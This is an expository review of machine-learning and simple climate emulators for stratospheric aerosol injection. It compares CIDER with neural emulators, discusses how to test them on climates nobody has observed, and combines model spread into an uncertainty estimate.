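*How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026) distinguishes simple climate models, which use simplified physics, from machine-learned emulators, which learn statistical relationships directly from data. CIDER is closer to a simple climate model, because its developers chose the equations in advance and used the simulations only to set the numbers in them. A neural network has a very flexible form with millions of adjustable numbers, and training determines nearly all of how it maps inputs to outputs.

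One type of emulator predicts the climate in a given period directly from the forcing in that period. The best example with injection data is Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flows, which *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* introduced together with its dataset, ClimateSuite. The network starts from random noise and gradually changes it into a map that fits the prescribed forcing. It first makes a coarse map of a whole decade, then refines it into years and finally into months. It can produce the 2060s without calculating the 2050s first. Starting from different noise gives another plausible climate under the same forcing, so the output includes natural variability as well as the forced response.

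The network's forcing inputs are carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and black carbon emissions, together with AOD. CIDER's first step is to calculate how much haze an injection plan would produce. The network does not do this, so a planner would need another model to supply the AOD.

Only a small part of ClimateSuite concerns injection. The ClimateSuite paper reports 39 injection experiments and 276 others, but its appendix lists only 16 injection scenarios, two of which are control runs without injection. The larger number may include repeated runs of the same scenario. Of the 14 scenarios with injection, 13 come from a single American model, CESM2-WACCM. These include constant injections of 12 million tonnes at CIDER's seven latitudes. The network and CIDER were therefore fitted to much the same injection simulations, and would probably share any error in them.

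The researchers kept the fourteenth scenario, an injection run from UKESM1, out of the training to test the network on injection in an unfamiliar model. Its error was 0.727, about 30% higher than the 0.561 on UKESM1's ordinary moderate-emissions scenario, which was also held out. An older type of network did worse, at 0.883. The network's global averages were close to the simulation for most of the run but less accurate at the start, when a real programme would be under the closest scrutiny.

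More data seems to help more than a bigger network. On a standard benchmark without injection, enlarging the network from 200 million to 600 million adjustable numbers raised the yearly error slightly, from 0.511 to 0.523. Training the larger network on ClimateSuite beforehand reduced the error to 0.491. The number of injection simulations therefore probably limits how well such a network can learn to predict the effects of injection.

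### Neural emulators that move one step at a time

Other networks work more like an Earth system model. They take the climate in one month or year, predict the next, and feed the prediction back in as the new starting point. This produces a history in which each year follows from the one before, but small errors can build up.

Potter, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks as Surrogate Models for Climate Simulation*, describe an early emulator from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Their network represents the globe as linked points, which avoids the distortion of a flat map, and it simulated 80 years in about 310 seconds. Its average temperature error was below 0.1 °C, but it consistently underestimated rainfall. The work was part of a project to assess the risks of aerosol injection, but the network could not have assessed an injection plan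 because the researchers trained it only on runs without injection. Carbon dioxide was not an input either. The calendar date stood in for rising emissions, so the network would have predicted the same warming whatever people emitted.

Potter and colleagues also trained a simpler network that did use AOD, to predict the temperature change that injection would cause over land. Its average error for a given place and month was about 2.2 °C, larger than the global cooling in most proposed programmes.

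*Studying Climate Intervention Scenarios with Data Science Methods* (Connolly, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, divides the problem among four networks. The first predicts next year's natural variability, the second adds the warming from carbon dioxide, the third predicts the aerosol optical depth that an injection plan would produce, and the fourth adds the resulting cooling. Subtracting each temperature prediction from the next shows how much each influence contributed. The emulator covers only annual temperatures on land.

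Connolly ran simulations specifically to train these networks. The injection site and rate changed at random every two years, with rates from 1 to 16 million tonnes a year, to cover many combinations. Connolly lost 72 of the planned 1,856 simulated years because the supercomputer was near the end of its life and kept failing. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) supports designing simulations for training instead of for realism. It used a simple climate model to search for the most informative scenarios, and an emulator trained on them had lower errors than a baseline emulator for every type of forcing tested.

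Connolly's four networks together reproduced the land temperatures of a well-known set of injection simulations, but some of the training data came from that same set. The AOD network, which uses each year's prediction to make the next, stayed accurate for 30 years on the randomised runs but started to drift after 15 years on the more realistic plan. The natural variability network did better than assuming that next year would be like this one, but worse than predicting a constant average. Connolly recommends the emulator for choosing which scenarios to simulate, and warns against relying on emulators alone for a decision this important.

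Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning*, built a more ambitious month-by-month emulator but did not train it on injection. It covers winds, humidity and temperature at many heights, as well as the upper ocean, and takes greenhouse gas concentrations, ozone and aerosols as inputs. On two scenarios outside its training set, its land temperature errors were slightly larger than those of an established statistical emulator in one and slightly smaller in the other.

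### New projects

Several groups hope to combine neural networks with conventional physics. In NeuralGCM, a hybrid atmospheric model, a physics-based solver calculates large-scale air motion and a neural network handles what the solver leaves out. Roesch, Bommer and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Safe Climate Cooling*, propose adapting it to solar geoengineering and checking, with methods for explaining neural networks, whether it has learned any physical relationships incorrectly. Their conference abstract describes a plan and has no results yet.

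A network can also replace just one slow part of an Earth system model. *Assessing Emulator Design and Training for Modal Aerosol Microphysics Parameterizations in E3SMv2* (2026) does this for the code that calculates how particles form and grow in the American model E3SM. The rest of the model stays the same, and the researchers can check the network directly against the code it replaces.

Reflective's *Multi-scale modeling system* describes a plan to connect four such networks, covering particle chemistry, mixing in the aircraft's plume, circulation in the stratosphere and the response of the wider atmosphere. The pilot links only particle chemistry and large-scale circulation. Reflective hopes to avoid delays like those in GeoMIP's most recent round, in which the scenarios were chosen in 2015, the simulations were complete by 2019 and the first paper came out in 2021.

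### What each kind gains and loses

The table compares CIDER with three of the neural emulators. They differ greatly in what a user has to provide and what comes out.

| Emulator | What the user supplies | What it produces | Time for a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Injection at seven latitudes; greenhouse gas forcing | Forced change in temperature, rainfall, evaporation and September sea ice | A few seconds or less for several decades |
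| Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flows | Emissions and a map of AOD | Monthly or yearly temperature and rainfall, with natural variability | One to two minutes for a century of months |
| Colorado State's four networks | Injection sites and rates; carbon dioxide; starting maps | Yearly land temperature, with natural variability | Much faster than an Earth system model |
| The month-by-month emulator without injection training | Gas concentrations, ozone and aerosols; a starting climate | Monthly atmosphere and upper ocean, with natural variability | About 1.5 minutes for 85 years |

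CIDER's simplicity matters little for questions about average temperature over several decades. Its main disadvantage is that it doesn't represent seasons or extremes, and a farmer or a dam operator needs to know about the dry season or the worst year in twenty. Its developers can include year-to-year variability by adding fluctuations from a simulation of the pre-industrial climate, but this assumes that injection would not change the fluctuations. Neural emulators could learn such changes if the training simulations contained enough of them. For this reason, the University of Chicago project has chosen weather extremes as its main target.

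Neural networks can also learn false relationships. Clyne and colleagues tested theirs by holding one gas at a time at its pre-industrial level. Without the rise in nitrous oxide, the emulated world was 2 °C cooler by 2100, about ten times the difference they expected from the physics. Carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide rise together in the training scenarios, so the network could not separate their effects. Similarly, sulphur and carbon dioxide increase together in simulations that hold the temperature steady, so a network trained only on those runs might learn the wrong effect for each. Simulations with constant or randomised injection help to separate the two.

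Emulators can also get the timing of warming wrong. When Clyne and colleagues suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, their emulator came within 1 °C of its final temperature in the first five years and then almost stopped warming, while the Earth system model kept warming slowly for decades. A version of the network trained with a different objective did warm gradually, though by too little. The researchers suspect that the original objective rewards a realistic climate for the current forcing, regardless of how the climate got there. A sudden end to injection would also be a jump in forcing, so an emulator with this flaw could exaggerate how quickly the heat returns. CIDER avoids the problem because its developers built the ocean's slow response into its equation.

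A network's error also depends on the random values its training starts from. Clyne and colleagues trained three copies of the network that differed only in these values, and the copies' errors differed by 22%. Fitting CIDER's 37 numbers involves no comparable randomness, although giving more weight to some training simulations than to others would change the result.

A developer could replace any of CIDER's four steps with a neural network, but Farley and colleagues advise caution. They cite the British model, for which CIDER gave the right temperature because two errors cancelled. They discovered this only because they could compare the emulator's AOD and climate response separately with the full model. Machine learning, they argue, tends to fit its training data too closely and often provides no explanation for its results, so similar cancelling errors would be harder to detect.

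The argument is strongest against a single network that goes from injection rates to regional temperature with no intermediate output to inspect. It is weaker against Connolly's design, where a separate network predicts AOD and anyone can check that prediction against a simulation. Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flows takes AOD as an input, so it cannot contain a hidden error in predicting AOD. But if a planner supplied it with AOD from another emulator, an error in that emulator could still cancel an error in Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flows, and the planner would have to check both to find out.

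## Testing an emulator on a climate nobody has observed

Planners can check an emulator only by comparing it with something more reliable. They can test how closely CIDER matches its Earth system model by running that model on a plan that wasn't used to train CIDER, as Farley and colleagues did. This doesn't test whether the Earth system model describes the real planet under injection, and the measurements needed for that don't exist because nobody has observed a sustained injection.

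Some neural emulators learn from the historical record instead of from simulations. Their developers usually test them on years held out of training. This works well for weather forecasts, because next week's weather will mostly resemble weather in the record, but it works badly for injection. In the record, carbon dioxide and surface temperature rise together while the stratosphere cools. Injection would hold the surface temperature steady, or lower it, while carbon dioxide kept rising, and the sulphate droplets would warm the stratosphere by absorbing infrared radiation. The held-out years contain the same relationships as the training years, so an emulator that has learned the wrong causes can still pass the test.

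Suppose the true temperature change is 0.5*x* − 0.5*y*, where *x* is the forcing from carbon dioxide and *y* is the sunlight reflected by particles, both in watts per square metre. Suppose also that *y* was a fifth of *x* in every year of the record. Two emulators trained on that record could learn quite different rules.

| Rule | Held-out year (*x* = 3, *y* = 0.6) | Injection (*x* = 4, *y* = 3) |
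|---|---|---|
| Truth: 0.5*x* − 0.5*y* | 1.2 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Emulator A: 0.4*x* | 1.2 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Emulator B: 0.6*x* − *y* | 1.2 °C | −0.6 °C |

Both emulators predict the held-out year without error, and more years from the same record would not distinguish them. A planner using emulator A would conclude that injection has no effect, while one using emulator B would overestimate its cooling by about a degree. Real forcings are less tightly correlated than these, but still correlated enough for the problem to arise.

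Falasca (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, using a small system of equations that mimics the structure of a climate model. Neural networks trained on extremely long runs of the system reproduced both its ordinary behaviour and its response to a disturbance, provided they were given every variable. When some variables were missing, as they always are in emulators of the real climate, success depended on which ones the modeller included and on how the network represented the rest.

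### Eight emulators and one record

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) sets the same task for many groups' emulators so that researchers can compare the results. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes the protocol. The emulators learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. They then simulate the atmosphere of recent decades, using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs. Carbon dioxide is left out because of a concern about overfitting, according to *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026). It rises so steadily that a network could use it as a proxy for the date.

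*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, November 2026) evaluated eight of these emulators. The emulators were trained on data from 1979–2014 and ran to 2024, so the last ten years were new to them. Each group supplied five runs. The study compared the emulators' trends from 1981 to 2014 with those in the ERA5 reanalysis and in physics-based models that used the same sea surface temperatures. It also used a second set of physics-based runs in which the oceans followed observations but greenhouse gases and all other forcings stayed at pre-industrial levels. The ranges in the table cover the middle 90% of runs.

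| Estimate | Land warming over 34 years |
|---|---|
| Reanalysis | 0.96 °C |
| Physics-based models, all forcings | 0.90 °C on average (0.63 to 1.06 °C) |
| Physics-based models, observed oceans only | 0.60 °C on average |
| AIMIP emulators, observed oceans only | −0.28 to 1.18 °C |

The emulators learned from the same data, so their disagreement comes from how the groups designed and trained the networks. One emulator made the land cool slightly, while the others warmed it by 0.26 to 1.24 °C. Three were 0.85 to 1.1 °C too cold over land in the held-out decade, but the best ones, including the hybrid model NeuralGCM, did about as well as the physics-based models. The emulators disagreed about as much as the physics-based models did on winds, but two to six times as much on temperature and moisture. Baxter and colleagues caution that the two spreads are not strictly comparable, because the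 emulators' spread also includes randomness in training.

Several emulators got the right trend for the wrong reason. Most of them reproduced the stratospheric cooling in the reanalysis. In physics-based models that cooling comes mainly from carbon dioxide and ozone, and the emulators had neither as an input. They had probably learned to associate warmer seas with a colder stratosphere, since the two occurred together in the training years.

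The emulator cBottle-1-3 reproduced the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle of roughly 28 months in which the winds above the equator reverse direction, only in the period it was trained on. Its correlation with the reanalysis was 0.98 in that period and −0.1 immediately afterwards. The emulator generates each month separately from the sea surface temperatures and the date, so it cannot simulate an oscillation, and Baxter and colleagues conclude that it was retrieving the winds it had seen in training. This matters for injection because these winds affect how the haze spreads out of the tropics.

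### When carbon dioxide stays fixed

Baxter and colleagues also tested ACE2-ERA5, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI that does take carbon dioxide as an input. They ran it 37 times with the observed rise in carbon dioxide and 37 times with the concentration fixed at its average over the training years. Both sets of runs used observed sea surface temperatures.

ACE2-ERA5 reproduced the historical warming when given the observed carbon dioxide. With carbon dioxide fixed, the land no longer warmed, and the warming of the air above the tropics almost disappeared. The physics-based models kept two-thirds of their land warming when their forcings stayed fixed, because warmer oceans heat the land through the air. The physics-based runs also held aerosols and ozone fixed and used pre-industrial levels, but the gap between the results is much too large for those differences to explain.

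Despite its errors elsewhere, ACE2-ERA5 kept 31% of an observed trend in Europe's summer winds when carbon dioxide was fixed, the same share as the physics-based models. An emulator can therefore represent the causes correctly for one variable and wrongly for another.

Ordinary forecast tests would not reveal how an emulator responds to carbon dioxide over decades. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the carbon dioxide input of ACE2-ERA5 had almost no effect on a six-hour forecast. In a long run of a sister model, however, holding carbon dioxide constant removed about 86% of the 1995–2014 trend in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which rises as the air below it warms. Developers train most such emulators to reduce forecast errors a few days ahead, according to *Artificial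 intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), whereas a climate simulation covers many years.

AIMIP includes one test outside the historical range, in which modellers warm the whole ocean surface uniformly by 2 °C or 4 °C. Pantiukhin and colleagues note that the emulators' responses diverged and that some emulators simulated cooling over land.

### What this implies for injection

Baxter and colleagues did not study injection, so the following is an inference from their results. Suppose a programme kept the oceans at today's temperature while carbon dioxide rose by as much as it did between 1981 and 2014. The physics-based models attribute roughly 0.3 °C of their 0.9 °C of land warming to forcings that act directly instead of through the oceans. If the effects add up, those models would show the land warming by about 0.3 °C. ACE2-ERA5 attributes nearly all the land warming to carbon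 dioxide, so it would probably show close to 0.9 °C. A minister who saw only the ACE2-ERA5 projection would think the programme was failing over land.

An emulator that follows the AIMIP protocol would go wrong in a different way. It has no input for the extra carbon dioxide or the haze, and its oceans would stay the same, so it would probably simulate today's stratosphere.

A more basic obstacle is that all these emulators need to be given the sea surface temperatures, which injection is mainly meant to change. Clyne and colleagues describe a common criticism of this approach, that the ocean temperatures already dictate most of the result. Later phases of AIMIP may include emulators that also simulate the ocean.

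Emulators trained on injection simulations are in a better position. CIDER, Connolly's four networks and Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flows have all learned from simulations with high carbon dioxide and a cooler surface, so their training data already broke the usual link between carbon dioxide and surface temperature. But they have learned only how one or two Earth system models respond. The closest available test of how they would handle an unobserved climate is to try them on an Earth system model they weren't trained on. In one such test, on an injection run from a British model, the error of Pyramid Flows was about 30% higher than on an ordinary scenario.

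### Scenarios the emulator has not seen

Researchers can also leave a whole scenario out of an emulator's training, instead of just a few years. The best evidence that neural emulators can extrapolate comes from ArchesClimate-SSP, a month-by-month emulator that Clyne and colleagues published in May 2026. They trained it without the highest emissions pathway in general use, in which carbon dioxide rises in 2081 above the highest level in the training data. The emulator tracked the full model's global warming closely to 2100. Its largest errors were in the Arctic, which warms fastest. When the researchers trained the same design on a Canadian climate model, it tracked that model's version of the pathway as well.

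This is evidence against the view that neural networks can only interpolate, but it is weaker evidence that an emulator can predict the effects of injection. The researchers had used this pathway while choosing the emulator's design, and they held back only one scenario, in which carbon dioxide peaks and then declines, for the final test. The high pathway also continues in a familiar direction, with more carbon dioxide and more warming. The emulator did badly when the researchers departed from that direction by quadrupling carbon dioxide overnight or removing nitrous oxide.

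A useful test of an injection emulator uses held-out scenarios that differ in kind from its training runs, like the three-party scenario that Farley and colleagues designed for CIDER. Even a successful test doesn't measure errors in the climate model that the emulator was trained to imitate.

### Removing or disturbing one input

An input-removal test holds one input at a fixed level, leaves the others alone and compares the change in the model's output with what physics predicts. It can expose faults that don't show up in the average error. Clyne and colleagues compared two versions of their network with typical errors of 0.98 °C and 0.99 °C, a difference far smaller than the variation between repeated trainings. When they held methane at its pre-industrial level, one version correctly predicted cooling, but the other predicted 0.33 °C of warming. The only difference was that the researchers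 had occasionally hidden some of the forcings from the first version during training, each 4% of the time, so that it had to learn to do without them.

The better version passed several other removal tests. Without the rise in carbon dioxide, it correctly simulated a colder lower atmosphere and a warmer stratosphere, although the surface cooled by 2.0 °C rather than the 1.5 °C the researchers expected. They also simulated the years since 1850 with pollution particles held at pre-industrial levels, an experiment the emulator had never seen. The effect on global temperature closely matched the full model's. This is encouraging for injection because it means a network can separate the cooling caused by reflective particles from the warming caused by gases. But these particles were mostly in the lower atmosphere, where they last only days and their effects on clouds are important.

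Other researchers disturb an input instead of removing it. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, warmed ACE2-ERA5's ocean one patch at a time and recorded how the radiation leaving the Earth changed. The resulting map agreed with established physics, though the emulator probably underestimated the response to historical warming. Falasca cites the same work as an example of an emulator that fails to capture cause and effect quantitatively. The two accounts are compatible, because an emulator can produce a sensible pattern of responses and still get their size wrong.

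*LUCIE-3D* (2025) reports that its emulator produced clearly different climates with rising and with constant carbon dioxide, and takes this as confirmation that the emulator had learned a physically consistent relationship. That conclusion seems too strong. ACE2-ERA5 also produces different climates in those two cases, but there the difference is a sign that too much of the warming depends on carbon dioxide. A removal test needs a physics-based run for comparison, to show how large the difference should be.

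For an emulator of aerosol injection, the equivalent runs would be one with rising carbon dioxide and no haze, and one with haze and no rise in carbon dioxide. Modellers can produce both with an Earth system model. If that model wrongly divides the climate response between carbon dioxide and haze, an emulator with the same error will pass the test.

### Training runs that separate the forcings

Preventing the confusion during training is better still. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (June 2026) describes a simple neural network trained only on six standard emissions pathways, in which the forcings rise and fall together. The researchers tested it on G6sulfur, a GeoMIP experiment in which sulphur injection limits warming while emissions stay high. The network followed the simple climate model it was copying until the injection began, then produced too little warming because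 it exaggerated how much sulphur cools.

The researchers then trained the same network on a single artificial scenario, which they had designed by repeatedly adjusting the emissions to reduce the network's errors. This version handled the injection experiment accurately, but the test was not independent because they had included the GeoMIP experiments among the targets when designing the scenario. They also tested it on scenarios they had not used in the design. On a group with bell-shaped carbon dioxide emissions, the typical score rose from −0.59 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than always predicting the average.

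The targets needed to be diverse. When a scenario was designed to do well only on two idealised carbon dioxide experiments, the network trained on it had an error across all the scenarios several times larger than that of the network trained on standard pathways.

These results fall far short of what planning an injection would require. The network predicts a single global temperature. The simple climate model treats sulphur as short-lived pollution in the lower atmosphere, so imitating injection required far more sulphur than anyone would release. The researchers describe this case as a stress test. In a more complex climate model, they tested only carbon dioxide.

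### Simple rivals, large ensembles and a past climate

A high score means little if a much simpler method scores just as well, or if the difference between two methods is smaller than the noise. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* cites work by Lütjens and colleagues (2025) to caution that success on a standard benchmark does not guarantee success in use, and that a test needs enough repeated simulations to separate the forced response from internal variability. In CIDER's parent model, averaging three runs leaves 0.07 °C of noise in a year's global temperature, while averaging fifty would leave less than 0.02 °C. If two emulators differ by 0.03 °C, a test against three runs may rank them by chance.

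In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (August 2026), Subel and Zanna tested a neural emulator of the ocean on a past climate and compared it with two simple baselines. They trained the emulator on about 290 years of a simulated pre-industrial climate, then gave it the surface heating, winds and sunlight from a simulation of the mid-Holocene, 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons. One baseline estimated the ocean at each point from the surface conditions there. The other used the same type of network as the emulator but had no information about the ocean's previous state.

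The emulator reproduced the pattern of change well. For the change in the seasonal temperature range of the upper Pacific, its correlation with the full model was 0.87, against 0.13 and 0.27 for the two alternatives. But the changes it predicted were about a third too weak, and it missed the slow changes in the deep ocean. On a standard El Niño index, the simplest alternative also reached a correlation of 0.90, so a good score on that index is no evidence that an emulator has learned how the ocean works.

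The mid-Holocene is an easier test than injection in some ways. Subel and Zanna chose it because conditions stay within the range of the training data. At most 0.01% of temperature and salinity values in any region fell outside that range, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with rising carbon dioxide. One of the emulator's inputs is the heat entering the ocean, which already reflects much of the change in climate. The test also compares the emulator with a simulation of the past, not with evidence from the past such as sediments or pollen.

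Even so, the weak response is a useful warning, because the researchers could rule out the usual explanation that the emulator was far outside its training data. Longer training did not reliably help. The emulator's average error could fall while its response to the new climate got worse, so a developer who stops training when the average error is lowest may choose the wrong version for predicting how the climate would change.

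### Volcanoes

Large volcanic eruptions are the only times scientists have measured the effects of a great deal of sulphur entering the stratosphere. Researchers could use those measurements to test whether an emulator that takes aerosol optical depth (AOD) as an input predicts about the right cooling for a known amount of haze, and whether it predicts that the stratosphere warms. They could also check the parent Earth system model against the same measurements, which most of the other tests don't allow.

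Few eruptions are available for testing an emulator. El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991 both fall within the AIMIP training period, so an emulator that reproduces the cool year after Pinatubo may have memorised it. A fair test would retrain the emulator without the years around one eruption, then supply the observed haze. This test could catch only large errors, because estimates of the cooling after Pinatubo range from 0.2 to 0.6 °C. It would not work on the current AIMIP emulators, which have no input for volcanic haze, so an eruption would affect their output only through the cooler sea surface.

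Clyne and colleagues suggest adding simulated eruptions to future training data, using experiments from VolMIP, a project that compares climate models' responses to volcanoes. This would help a network learn the effects of stratospheric particles alone. But a simulated eruption, like Pinatubo, is a poor guide to decades of continuous injection.

### Record weather and changing seasons

Record-breaking weather tests an emulator on real events that lie beyond its training data. The results depend on the type of emulator. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reviews work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that AI models were worse than a leading physics-based model at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. They tested models that produce a single best forecast. Training such a model on squared error makes it predict something close to the average outcome,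 so extremes look milder.

Models that produce a range of possible forecasts did better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that they missed far fewer heat records than the physics-based forecasts did. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes. The evidence no longer supports the blanket claim that neural networks cannot predict anything more extreme than their training data. But a weather forecast starts from today's observed atmosphere, which already contains the effects of all the forcings up to now, so the model does not have to work out how a new forcing would change the climate, which an injection emulator must do. These results also leave open whether the injection emulator's stated range of outcomes is wide enough.

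Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, propose using the seasons as a stand-in for climate change, because the laws of physics stay the same from winter to summer while conditions change a great deal. They trained up to 200 small networks per region to estimate rainfall, first on the cooler season and then, separately, on the years 1979–1988. In three of the four regions studied, the networks that performed best on the warmer season also tended to perform best on 2019–2025. The test needs no new simulations and can expose a fragile emulator early. Its changes are also realistic, unlike the uniform ocean warming in AIMIP's test, which would never happen. But summer and winter have nearly the same carbon dioxide level and no injected haze, so doing well across the seasons is weak evidence that an emulator can separate the effects of carbon dioxide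 and haze.

### Valid for a particular use

*How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* applies an idea from the philosophy of science called adequacy for purpose, which it credits to Parker (2020). A model is good or bad for a particular task in a particular context, and can't be judged by its accuracy score alone. For example, emulators that give daily averages may be accurate but useless for forecasting wind power, which changes within hours.

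If a scientist uses CIDER to choose which of a thousand injection plans deserves a full simulation, its 13% underestimate of the cooling in a small programme does little harm, because the Earth system model will correct it. The same error, or the cancelling errors in CIDER's version of the British model, would matter much more if a government used the emulator to decide how much sulphur to release. A claim about rainfall in one country would need separate evidence.

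Most emulators have never been through this kind of check, because few people use them for a specific purpose. In June 2026, the researchers behind the framework reviewed the 60 papers that had cited the original ACE2 paper and found that only two had used the emulator to answer a practical question. Developers could learn little from the other 58 about how the emulator performs when someone relies on it.

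Held-out simulations of unfamiliar plans are a good test of whether an emulator can predict what a particular Earth system model would show for a new plan. But a farmer in the Sahel who wants to know whether the rains would actually fail needs evidence from outside that model, including observations of how rainfall there has responded to past changes in forcing.

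## How uncertain an emulator's answer is

CIDER's typical error in global temperature was 0.075 °C in its best test against the full model. The real climate could differ from the emulator's map for other reasons, some of which could cause much larger differences.

### Where the errors come from

Internal variability makes any single year unpredictable, however good the model is. Every climate model also contains numbers that its builders cannot measure directly, such as how readily small droplets merge, and other plausible values would give different results. Structural uncertainty comes from the builders' choices, such as which processes to leave out and which formulas to use for clouds, and it shows up when different models disagree under the same forcing. The emulator adds further error because it does not reproduce its parent model exactly.

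The last source of error is the scenario. The world may not follow the injection plan and emissions pathway the user entered, and the effect on the results can be large. *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) compares two GeoMIP experiments over periods when each cooled the planet by about 1.4 °C. The older experiment injected near the equator under high emissions, and its average results imply that global rainfall fell about 0.09 mm a day below the reference climate. The newer one injected at 30° north and south under moderate emissions, and the shortfall was about 0.02 mm a day. Part of that difference arose because the experiments used different sets of models. *Scenarios for modeling solar radiation modification* (2022) describes "a degree of arbitrariness" in the scenarios researchers simulate, which makes results hard to compare.

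### Adding the errors together

If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

σ²(total) = σ²(variability) + σ²(emulator) + σ²(structure)

Squaring the errors gives the largest one most of the weight. CIDER's developers report the first two, 0.12 °C for a single year's variability and 0.075 °C for the emulator's misfit. The third has to come from a comparison of physics-based models.

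In the newest comparison, by Lee and colleagues, four Earth system models simulated the same moderate emissions, with injection starting in 2035. In each model, a feedback controller adjusted the amount injected to hold global temperature at that model's own 2020–2039 average. In 2065–2084, the injection cooled the planet by 1.43 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35 °C between models.

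Each model injected a different amount, so that spread does not show what one fixed plan would do. The last column of the table converts the results to a steady injection of 12 million tonnes a year. It assumes that cooling is proportional to the amount injected, which was roughly true in most of these models.

| Model | Cooling needed | Injection (million tonnes a year) | Cooling per million tonnes | Distance from target at 12 million tonnes |
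|---|---|---|---|---|
| CESM (United States) | 1.28 °C | 11.7 | 0.109 °C | −0.03 °C |
| E3SM (United States) | 1.49 °C | 15.0 | 0.099 °C | +0.30 °C |
| MIROC (Japan) | 1.07 °C | 8.9 | 0.120 °C | −0.37 °C |
| UKESM (United Kingdom) | 1.88 °C | 14.5 | 0.130 °C | +0.32 °C |

The same plan leaves the world about a third of a degree too warm in two models and slightly more than a third too cool in another. The standard deviation of the last column is 0.33 °C, which gives this sum:

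| Source of error | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Internal variability in a single year | 0.12 °C | 0.0144 |
| Emulator's misfit | 0.075 °C | 0.0056 |
| Structural differences between models | 0.33 °C | 0.1089 |
| Total | 0.36 °C | 0.1289 |

The total, 0.36 °C, is almost five times the emulator's error of 0.075 °C. If CIDER reproduced its parent model perfectly, the total would fall only to 0.35 °C. The emulator's error is probably even smaller, because much of the 0.075 °C could be noise in the three runs that CIDER was compared with. Removing that noise would leave an error of about 0.03 °C.

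Averaging over time reduces variability. If each year's fluctuation were independent of the last, a twenty-year average would contain less than 0.03 °C of variability. Warm and cool spells can last for several years, so the true figure is somewhat higher. Averaging over more years or runs does not reduce the structural disagreement between models.

The structural figure is itself uncertain. If the four models were random draws from a normal distribution of possible models, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread would be about 0.19 to 1.2 °C. But they are not random draws, because all four represent droplet sizes in the same general way, two share versions of the same aerosol code, and their developers have compared all four with the 1991 Pinatubo eruption. Lee and colleagues therefore warn that the models' close agreement on cooling per tonne may not mean they are right.

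In their results, CESM and UKESM produce more haze per tonne of sulphur dioxide but less cooling per unit of haze, while E3SM and MIROC do the reverse. The two differences cancel, much as two errors cancelled when CIDER copied the British model. Adding the variances of errors overstates the total variance when the errors tend to offset each other and understates it when they tend to reinforce each other. Nobody knows whether the offset in these models reflects real physics or an accident of how developers tuned them.

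The answer also depends on which models are trusted. MIROC's average temperature for 2020–2039 is only 0.9 °C above its pre-industrial level, while the observed average for 2015–2024 was already about 1.24 °C above pre-industrial. Dropping MIROC as too cool would cut the spread from 0.33 to 0.20 °C. UKESM, at 2.0 °C, may be too warm, but dropping it too would leave two models, too few to estimate the spread usefully.

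If the planet ended up too warm, the operators of a real programme would probably adjust the amount they inject, as the controllers did in the simulations. Much of the uncertainty would then be about the amount of sulphur rather than global temperature. In the simulations, that amount ranged from 8.9 to 15.0 million tonnes a year.

Adjusting the total would not remove the differences between regions. At the end of the experiment, CESM had cooled most of the northern hemisphere too much and most of the southern too little, while MIROC and UKESM still had leftover warming at one or both poles. The haze was about 1.5 times as thick at the poles as in the tropics in MIROC, but 3.5 times as thick in E3SM. Even without injection, the rain over the tropical Pacific moved south in CESM and north in E3SM as the planet warmed. The 0.36 °C is therefore a poor guide to how wrong a rainfall map for one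 country might be.

### What the displays show

Reflective's public Simulator shows a shaded band around its temperature curve. Reflective calls the band model uncertainty and says it comes from the spread of three variants of the same model in a given year. But the simulations behind the tool come in sets of three runs that share the same physics, so the band probably shows little besides internal variability.

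Three runs are also too few to estimate variability well. If the band covers the range of the three runs, a fourth run of the same model would fall outside it half the time, because each of the four is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. With a standard deviation of 0.12 °C, three runs span about 0.2 °C on average. The four models in the table span about 0.7 °C under a fixed plan.

In the Simulator's normal mode, the temperature curve with injection is flat by design, so structural uncertainty would matter most for the amount of sulphur and the cost. Reflective's *Simulating the impacts of SAI deployment* (2024), which explains the Simulator's first version, fits the amount to simulations from CESM alone and multiplies it by $2,223 to $2,987 a tonne to get the cost. The cost comes to $26–35 billion a year for the injection that CESM needed in the GeoMIP experiment. Using all four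 models' amounts would widen the range to $20–45 billion.

Reflective acknowledged that relying on one model was a limitation and planned to add others. It also argued that this was not too worrying, because earlier studies had found that models differ less in their response to injection than to greenhouse gases. Comparing the few available models would therefore not represent the overall uncertainty well. The newer results support part of this, since the four models agree closely on cooling per tonne. But uncertainty about greenhouse warming remains when a planner adds injection, because the amount of warming determines how much the planner must offset. The models needed such different amounts of injection mainly because they disagreed about greenhouse warming.

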